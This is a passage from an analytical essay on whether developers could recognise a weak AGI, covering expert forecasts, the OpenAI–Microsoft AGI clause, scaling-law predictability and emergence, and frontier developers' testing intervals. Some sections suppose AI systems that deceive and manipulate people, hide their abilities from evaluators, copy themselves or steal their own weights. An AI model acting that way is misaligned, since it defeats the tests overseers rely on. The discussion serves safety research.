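A footnote in the same article describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. If it does, the median expert expects this to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The dates assume that agreement happens at all, so to get the overall chance you have to multiply:

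By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

These products are approximate, because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date. Still, "AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary of the survey, because the typical expert thought agreement by 2050 was less likely than not.

The answers combine an estimate of when such a system will exist with an estimate of how long the panel would take to accept it. An expert who expected the system in 2035, followed by fifteen years of argument, would give the same date as one who expected it in 2050, with immediate agreement. The question also doesn't apply to a weak AGI, which couldn't outperform good professionals in every desk job and might cost far more than five times as much as a person.

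Small changes in wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers that Grace led, published in 2017. One group gave a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers had no real model of the future. A commenter suggested more charitably that the first group had just given dates for particular jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

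Experts can also disagree with a claim that a system is AGI because they doubt the method used to build it. Chen and colleagues mention a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers thought that scaling up current systems was unlikely to produce AGI. Chen and colleagues think that current systems already have general intelligence, so either they are wrong, or most of those researchers were using a stricter definition or were wrong about the systems. We can't tell which from the percentage alone.

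The panel's forecasts of a measurable quantity were easier to check. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the rise the experts expected by December had already happened. One forecast is weak evidence that experts generally underestimate AI progress, but it is a reason not to be reassured when they think something is far away.

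### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on whether AGI existed. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, traces what followed. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The slow learner would almost certainly fail that financial test, though a drilled system could pass it.

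Until October 2025, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) said that under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI was verified. The announcement didn't define AGI or name anyone on the panel.

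An early declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft, so it made sense to have outsiders check for a false alarm. The procedure wasn't meant to catch an AGI that OpenAI had missed, and it couldn't have, because the panel's job began only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built a weak AGI and mistaken it for an ordinary model, nobody would have asked the panel to assess it.

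In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and the published terms leave the panel nothing to decide. Willison infers from the wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this.

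### How much weight agreement deserves

Experts would probably be divided on whether a weak AGI existed, regardless of the truth, because they don't share a definition and the available tests don't distinguish the two cases well. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they would be divided if a weak AGI existed and a 98% chance if none did. Observing that they are divided would then have a likelihood ratio of 95/98, or about 0.97, and should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether one exists. A developer therefore can't treat the lack of agreement as a sign that its model is safe to enlarge.

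With the same figures, agreement that the system is general would have a ratio of 5/2, or 2.5. This is some evidence, but much less than the number of experts might suggest, because the opinions of a hundred researchers who have read the same benchmark results are mostly not independent. Agreement would be more convincing if it included people who had examined the model separately, or who had said beforehand that they expected it to fail. Agreement would also tend to come late, because many experts use a human standard and wouldn't agree until the system was no longer weak.

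In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader proposed asking AI researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and another suggested also asking how much warning it would give. Evaluators could do something similar before testing a model. Each expert would write down how likely a weak AGI and a drilled system would each be to get a certain result. Even experts who will never agree on what "AGI" means could do this, as long as they accepted those two descriptions for the exercise. If the ratio between the two probabilities differed from one expert to another, they would at least know which test result they disagreed about.

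Yudkowsky expected that whenever someone proposed an alarm, someone else would propose a different one. That would be a serious obstacle to a worldwide rule, but a single developer can choose its own rule. For example, it could commit to pausing when the experts' median odds passed 1 to 20. The staff who ordered the pause would then be following a rule, so none of them would have to be the first to say that the model was an AGI.

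## Whether ability rises smoothly as resources grow

A rule for pausing is useful only if worrying evidence appears before the dangerous model does. A developer that adds resources slowly hopes that each new model will be only a little more capable than the last, so that it has time to test and react. This works only if small increases in resources produce small increases in ability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. It openly assumes that general ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps, and calls this assumption approximate continuity.

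Approximate continuity does not assume that ability rises smoothly over time. Suppose AI agents took over a laboratory's research and did ten years' worth of human work in a month. The laboratory's models might improve enormously in that month, but approximate continuity would still hold because research effort had also grown enormously. A developer that tracked progress only against time would get very little warning.

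Shah and colleagues can tolerate some jumps, on three conditions:

- The jumps are not too large. A model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
- They are not too frequent, so the developer can afford to deal with the few that happen.
- They are not too general. If only one narrow ability leaps ahead, the model's other weaknesses will probably still stop it from carrying out a complicated plan.

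The capability jump that Ruthenis fears would be both too large and too general.

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. General ability in AI has not tended to jump so far. Narrow abilities have sometimes jumped, but hardly ever from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Finally, they are unconvinced by the specific proposals for how a future jump might happen.

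### Predicting large models from small ones

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who train small models, draw a curve through the results, and check whether a larger model lands on it. The curve for loss, the model's error in predicting text, is remarkably regular:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and E is the error that no model could avoid, because nobody can predict every word. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to small models. If b were 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the avoidable error.

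A developer cares more about what the model can do. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, therefore added a second curve, from loss to the average error on 17 tasks. They trained 104 models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, on three collections of text. They then predicted the largest models' results from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate:

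| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 81.96% |

Only the average across tasks was easy to predict. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, so a prediction of the average can be accurate even when predictions of individual abilities are poor.

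The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues began with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million weights scored ten points above chance. This excluded from the main test any ability that small models lack entirely, which is the kind that might appear suddenly. They report that adding tasks on which models scored near chance did not overturn their results. But the prediction depended on including a fairly large model among the small ones. When they left out the one with 1.4 billion weights, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

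Owen (2024), whose results Shah and colleagues summarise, predicted scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, across a tenfold increase in compute. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. Errors of that size rule out a leap from failure to mastery on the benchmarks as a whole, but a developer who expected a score of 50% might still get 70%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models rather than training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. (A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in the same way.) They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's eight scores to a few numbers.

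To see how this works with two tests, picture each model as a dot on a graph, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is a model's position along the length of the cloud, and the second is its position across the width. If we put both tests on the same scale and their correlation is r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

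share = (1 + r) ÷ 2

With a correlation of 0.8, a single number captures 90% of the differences between models.

Across Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the scores. Within each family, every tenfold increase in compute raised it by about the same amount. According to Shah and colleagues, this held over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

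The lines differed between model families because some developers got more ability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could still use the components to predict harder things. For example, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent.

This evidence all dates from before 2025 and mostly concerns models trained only to predict text. It is good evidence that average ability rose smoothly over that range.

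### Is the common factor general intelligence?

The first component may not measure general intelligence, although psychologists interpret the common factor in people's test scores that way.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, looked for the same pattern in 591 language models. A single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and larger models tended to have more of it, with diminishing returns. They called it "artificial general ability", but in their subtitle they ask whether it indicates general intelligence or only achievement, which in psychology means what someone has been taught.

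Other studies found a factor of a similar kind:

| Study | Models | Share of variation from one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 | 90% |

The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests and models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling across 29 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a programming test and a hard knowledge test. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a smaller second component distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, as Anthropic's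 Claude models typically were.

Even a very strong common factor would be poor evidence of general intelligence. If people could answer quiz questions only by copying from encyclopaedias of different sizes, their scores in botany and medieval French history would rise together, because larger encyclopaedias have more about both. Similarly, developers who spend more on training tend to get a model that has practised more of everything, so drilled systems of different sizes would also produce a common factor. Comparing models released years apart has the same effect because, as Epoch AI points out, they differ on almost any task. Many benchmarks may also test the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests.

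The factor also describes differences between models. If every model in the sample had the same general-intelligence component, that component would contribute nothing to the factor, because it would not make the models' scores differ.

### Sudden abilities and the way of scoring them

These averages rise smoothly, but many individual abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their typical graph stays flat while small models perform no better than chance, then rises sharply as models get larger.

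In three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The paper's clearest warning concerns a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example. Because scores had not risen with model size, its developers wrongly guessed that making the model larger would not help, and they suspected a fault in the design or the training objective. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later passed the test without the redesign they had proposed.

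Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is:

p¹⁰, where p is the chance of getting each token right

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
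|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The model's accuracy per token rises by only 19 points, but its score on whole answers rises from 11% to 90%. At 50% accuracy per token, it would get only about one answer in a thousand right. It would probably score zero on a 100-question test, and the evaluator would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

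Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. Shah and colleagues cite *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) for this effect of the wrong answers. The paper looks further into why scores are much harder to predict than loss.

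Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench relied on two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct choice from a list. Finally, they made an "emergent" ability appear in a simple image network by counting its copies of pictures as successes only when the error fell below a cutoff.

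They claim only that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that emergence never happens. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved on six of their tasks while the scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that this did not allow anyone to predict when the scores would rise.

The strict score is often the one that matters. A password with nine of its ten characters right doesn't work, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. Shah and colleagues, who defend continuity, accept this and add that choosing a smooth measure after the jump may be hindsight. A smooth measure gives warning only if someone was tracking it before the jump. Counting correct digits is an obvious choice for arithmetic, but nobody knows what would count as a partly correct answer for general intelligence, so an evaluator wouldn't know which gradual measure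 to plot.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Later studies found thresholds in ability that remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate points in their training on two broad exams, including MMLU. They measured ordinary accuracy and two more gradual scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. All three stayed flat until the loss had fallen to a certain level and then improved, even though loss itself may fall smoothly with compute.

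Some thresholds come from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. A network with too few layers cannot solve it, however the answers are scored. The task is very artificial, though, and someone who understood it could predict the threshold by counting the layers.

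*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that models of the same size can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it, depending on the random numbers used to start their training. If 10% of training runs acquire an ability at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after that, the average rises gradually even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer usually trains only one model of the largest size, so it can't count on getting the average result.

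*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains some reported cases of sudden change in behaviour, but not all. It is still unknown whether such changes reflect a real change inside the model.

None of these cases is as dramatic as the jump Shah and colleagues worry about. In most reported cases of emergence, the score rose by less than 50 points. Shah and colleagues searched for rises from chance to over 90% in one step and found only a few. These included GPT-3's result on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because language models were likely to get it wrong. Training compute rose more than tenfold in the GPT-3 case and about tenfold in the GPT-4 case, so smaller steps might have shown a more gradual rise.

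### The Capabilities Index

An individual benchmark is useless for following progress over many years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date on a scale with different units. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

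expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 4, a model 0.55 units below that level scores about 10%, and one 0.55 units above it scores about 90%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gave GPT-4 a value of 1.60 and GPT-5 a value of 2.65. The best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, and a straight line fitted the trend reasonably well. At that rate, the score on the benchmark in the example would rise from 10% to 90% in two years with no change in the pace of underlying progress.

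The index is better than any single benchmark for noticing a general jump in ability, and Ho and colleagues show that the method can detect a rapid acceleration. But it tracks ability over time, while approximate continuity concerns ability relative to resources. A straight line over time could hide a jump in a year when a developer added few resources, and a sudden acceleration might only mean that developers had greatly increased their resources.

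Whether the line looks straight also depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. If we stretched the upper part of the index, progress across the same models would seem to accelerate. A very large leap would still be visible, because a model would pass many tests that all its predecessors had failed, but a moderate one could look like steady growth.

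Reducing each model to one number can hide other jumps, because a leap in a single ability might barely move the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability has more than one dimension, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse than predicted on a test with images.

The best official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. This may be a recent example of such a leap, though practice on similar games could explain part of the rise. We can't tell whether it was a jump in Shah and colleagues' sense without knowing how much compute, data and research effort went into each model.

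### Predictions since 2025

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that individual abilities are harder to predict than they had seemed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed models from two earlier projects, including Gadre and colleagues', and found no predictable curve on most tasks. As models grew, scores sometimes fell, varied without a trend, or rose suddenly. A curve that worked with one collection of training text could fail with another. Better measurement might solve some of these problems, according to the paper. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study that found reliable curves for as few as 39% of tasks.

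The same paper reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next word, tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer could therefore learn what a planned model will do by examining an older one with the same perplexity. This doesn't help with the largest model in the world, because no older model has reached a perplexity as low. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* also found that lower perplexity does not always bring better scores.

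Compute has also become a poorer guide to ability, because developers now do so much further training after a model has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of compute in the first stage can differ greatly after this further training. Compute is a similarly poor guide to gains from elicitation, which is why Shah and colleagues treat a powerful new technique, discovered by outsiders after a model's release, as a possible source of jumps in ability.

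### What a smooth average can hide

Average performance can rise smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) notes that a network may gain several abilities at about the same time, which makes its average loss look smooth. Suppose a benchmark covers 1,000 skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If each increase in resources adds 20 skills, the average score rises in a straight line, by two percentage points each time. The line would look the same even if one of those skills were the ability to devise new methods.

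The benchmarks behind these curves also consist mostly of familiar kinds of task, so they measure a model's level much better than its breadth. If Ruthenis is right that a new general-intelligence component would contribute almost nothing at first, the curve should stay smooth while the component forms. Similarly, the scores of the small network that learned modular addition did not rise until its general method was mostly in place. We would expect smooth curves so far if there is no line, but also if a model has only just crossed it or hasn't reached it yet.

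They do count against some versions of his view. Ruthenis thought the component would probably be powerful from the start, and such a component should have produced a large, general jump in ability soon after it formed. The older models showed no such jump, which is evidence that none of them had a component that was powerful from the start.

Shah and colleagues also argue from the history of technology. Katja Grace led a search for sudden progress that found several cases in which some measure leapt ahead by more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate, but they were rare. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because when thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. Solving one rarely transforms the whole, because the unsolved ones still hold it back.

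Shah and colleagues' argument is good for most of the smaller problems but weakest for the last one. Ruthenis's machine has ten necessary parts. The argument applies fully to the first nine, since the machine still doesn't work after each is added, but adding the tenth makes it start. The underlying disagreement is whether AI is like this machine. A record of smooth progress can't settle that, because improvements to the first nine parts could also have produced such a record.

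Shah and colleagues come closest to this worry when they discuss threshold effects. For example, once a model's reasoning is coherent enough, many new abilities might become possible at once. They find this the most convincing argument for a future jump. They reply that thresholds are common in other technologies, yet large jumps are rare. They also point out that although step-by-step prompting helps only models above a certain size, average scores with it rise smoothly. Treating a jump as unlikely is a reasonable starting estimate, but it assumes that general intelligence is like the other thresholds. They acknowledge that no theory rules out a jump.

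A new training method could cause a jump in ability even if there is no threshold to cross. Shah and colleagues expect a new method to have its own smooth curve, but one that might begin well above the old one. They think such a large jump is unlikely. They exclude a complete change of paradigm from their assumption, because it would require them to reconsider their whole approach.

A smaller step has already happened. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and that of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, at 2.28. The difference is nearly a year of progress at the average rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 1.97 in the meantime, so the rise was partly gradual, but a curve relating ability only to the compute used to train earlier models would not have accounted for o1's gain.

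A developer that adopts a new method therefore can't rely on its old curve. It could first try the method on a series of small models and draw a new curve. Gadre and colleagues' prediction became much worse without their largest model, which suggests that the series would have to include some fairly large and expensive models. The developer should also measure learning, for example by counting the attempts each model needs to master an invented game. A model that suddenly needed far fewer attempts would be worth investigating even if its average score matched the prediction.

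## Raising resources slowly as a check

In 2023, one of Ruthenis's commenters suggested that a developer might not need to recognise a weak AGI if it could recognise the slightly stronger system that came next. The developer would very slowly give an almost human-level system more resources and privileges (what it is allowed to use or change). If the system was an unnoticed weak AGI, a small addition would make it mildly superhuman, and the developer could recognise it then.

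Raising resources slowly avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is telling the slow learner from the drilled system while the slow learner is still weak. The developer would only have to notice when a system had begun to outperform people at almost everything, and stop in time. The plan relies on capability growing roughly continuously with resources, so that a small increase doesn't take a system from below human level to far above it.

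### Whether the visible stage is safe

The commenter's argument allowed for a jump in capability, as long as it ended somewhat below human level and ability rose gradually after that. If the jump ended low enough, developers could study the system and correct their mistakes as it grew. Ruthenis had argued that progress wouldn't stall at human level, but the commenter wasn't claiming that it would.

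Ruthenis agreed that the basic idea of scaling up slowly was workable, but he thought an AGI would become noticeable too late. He wouldn't want to experiment on a mildly superhuman system, because he thought even an artificial genius could kill everyone. He also expected such a system to be very good at deceiving and manipulating people, and compared working with one to handling an extremely dangerous chemical with bare hands. In his view, developers would therefore have to catch an AGI while it was still "asymptomatic".

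The commenter doubted that mildly superhuman systems could clearly defeat everyone. One reason was that the developer of such a system might not have enough computing power to run it for the equivalent of a billion years. The commenter also suggested strengthening the world's defences so that researchers could study these systems more safely.

The number of copies matters a great deal. One system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person, confined to a laboratory's computers, has roughly as much power as a brilliant prisoner. A million copies thinking at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking in a year. The commenter's doubt is reasonable if the developer runs only a few copies and watches them closely, but it is less reassuring after a missed detection, because the developer might sell the improved version to millions of customers before anyone recognised what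 it was.

Ruthenis also expected training to give the general-intelligence component a growing share of the model's compute. If that share rose from 1% to 50%, the component would have fifty times as much compute even if the model's total compute stayed the same. A developer that raises the total slowly limits this growth only indirectly.

### How large a step leaves room to stop

A simple model with invented numbers shows what slow scaling can achieve. Suppose a system's generality becomes detectable when its effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) reaches D, and the system becomes dangerous at 8D. The developer tests the system after each step and stops as soon as a test detects generality. In the worst case, the last system to go unnoticed was just short of D, so the next one is almost a full step beyond D. The room left is then:

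smallest factor left before danger = 8 ÷ step size

| Increase between tests | Latest point of detection | Smallest factor left before danger | Tests during a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | just under 2D | 4 | about 10 |
| 4 times | just under 4D | 2 | about 5 |
| 10 times | just under 10D | none | 3 |

With tenfold steps, a system that goes unnoticed between 0.8D and D grows past the danger point before the next test. If the last unnoticed system is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1D and D on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about one in ten.

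Smaller steps also give an unreliable test more chances to work. Suppose a test detects generality only 60% of the time once it is detectable. Doubling always allows three tests between D and 8D, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.4³, or about 6%. Fourfold steps allow only one or two tests in that range, so the chance of missing is 40% or 16%. Similar tests of similar systems tend to fail together, so the advantage of small steps would be smaller in practice.

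More tests also bring more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one, compared with 14% for three. A developer that stops for weeks after each alarm will be tempted to raise resources in larger steps or make the test less sensitive.

Testing also takes time, and a developer may continue training while it waits for the result. On fixed hardware, a training run uses compute at a steady rate, so a run that has lasted 30 days when a month-long test begins will have used twice as much compute by the time the test ends. The factor of 4 that doubling left would then shrink to 2, unless the developer paused training or was testing a model that had already finished training.

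Better elicitation can use up the remaining margin without any further training. Suppose the developer detects generality just below 2D and stops. A few months later, someone finds a prompting method or a set of tools that improves the system's performance as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. The system now performs like one at nearly 10D, past the danger point. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase on suitable tasks, so a factor of 4 is a thin margin.

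All this assumes that generality becomes detectable before it becomes dangerous. If we swap the two points, so that danger begins at D and detection at 8D, no step size helps. Smaller steps would only give the developer a larger number of reassuring results about systems that were already dangerous.

Ruthenis and his commenter disagree mainly about whether a system would become detectable or dangerous first as its resources rise. A system needs considerable abilities to do great harm, and a good test should be able to detect them, which supports the commenter's view that detection comes first. Danger is more likely to come first, as Ruthenis argues, if the system can hide its abilities or if the evaluators test the wrong ones. Nobody has measured either point for general intelligence, so the gap between them could be a factor of 8, 100 or less than 1.

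### The intervals developers chose

Several developers have used a version of this scheme for particular dangers. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch improvements in tools and in training after a model's first stage.

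Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level it was worried about, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. With a fourfold interval between tests, a model could be almost four times past the warning point when tested, leaving a buffer of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could safely continue during the tests. In a run that had lasted 60 days, a month of testing would use up all of this remaining buffer.

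The choice of a factor of four puzzled one forum reader, who pointed out that a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could be in training untested. The three-month limit would eventually require a test, but a lot might happen in three months. Anthropic itself said that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling.

OpenAI chose that smaller step in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's promise to evaluate all its leading models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, explains that the evaluators would first train a copy of the model to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test it with and without its safeguards. Google DeepMind set the widest interval of the three in its framework of May 2024, aiming to test at every sixfold increase in effective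 compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A sixfold interval would have used up the whole of a buffer the size of Anthropic's, so Google DeepMind needed a larger one.

These intervals were informed guesses, chosen partly to keep testing manageable. None was based on measuring how quickly a model goes from detectable to dangerous. They still established the useful principle that a developer should decide when to test before it knows whether the result will be inconvenient.

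### What the tests looked for

The early policies were meant to catch dangerous abilities, not general intelligence. Anthropic's 2023 tests checked whether a model would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, beginning with biological weapons. They also checked for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a list of tasks.

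OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. It graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would release a model only if its risks were medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if they were high or lower. OpenAI also promised to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers missing from its list.

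The autonomy category comes closest to a test for AGI. A model reached the medium level if it could reliably carry out a varied chain of actions, such as completing a small freelance job. It reached the critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself. A drilled system might reach the medium level by practising common kinds of job, while the slow learner might fail at all of them.

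Anthropic's way of saving money would make this problem worse. Evaluators could begin with a cheap test, such as a multiple-choice quiz, and run thorough tests only if the model did well. The slow learner would fail the quiz, so nobody would find out how well it could learn. Starting with a quiz is sensible when a dangerous ability depends on knowledge, because a model that knows no biology can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

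The trigger has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute by performance. A K-fold increase means that a model has improved on relevant tasks as much as if the developer had trained the earlier model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on material such as coding and science, but said the method was still an open research question. If a new general-intelligence component added almost nothing to performance on such material, it wouldn't bring the next test any closer.

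### How the rules changed

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024. Its most recent tests had been three days late, a minor delay. More seriously, Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that some tests had left out basic elicitation. The evaluators hadn't asked the model to reason step by step, or hadn't let it try a question many times and keep the best answer. In one domain, they hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

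Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who worked on the policy said more precisely that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That may well be right for the models of 2024, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that each of the missing techniques was worth more than a factor of 6 on some tasks. For a model closer to the threshold, leaving out either technique could have used up the whole buffer.

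The new version kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing couldn't yet support a precise figure. It believed the lack of a precise buffer posed little risk while abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

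This version also shifted the burden of proof to the developer. If the developer couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as if the model had crossed it. For a model just below a threshold, the officer in charge could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

Such a rule is attractive for weak AGI because it doesn't let a developer treat ignorance as safety. But it works only if a good test can show that a model is not general. With current tests, a developer could rarely show this for a capable model, so it would have to treat nearly all capable models as weak AGIs. A threshold stated as odds, such as 1 to 20, would be more practical because the developer could sometimes stay below it.

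Anthropic found that even specific thresholds were hard to judge. In February 2026 it decided that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Later that month it rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) used biology as an example to explain the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

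Even a test that can detect general intelligence is useless as a check if the developer raises compute again before the result arrives. Developers therefore have to keep each increase small and wait for the results before making the next one, and competition makes waiting difficult.

### What the current policies require

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The third version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

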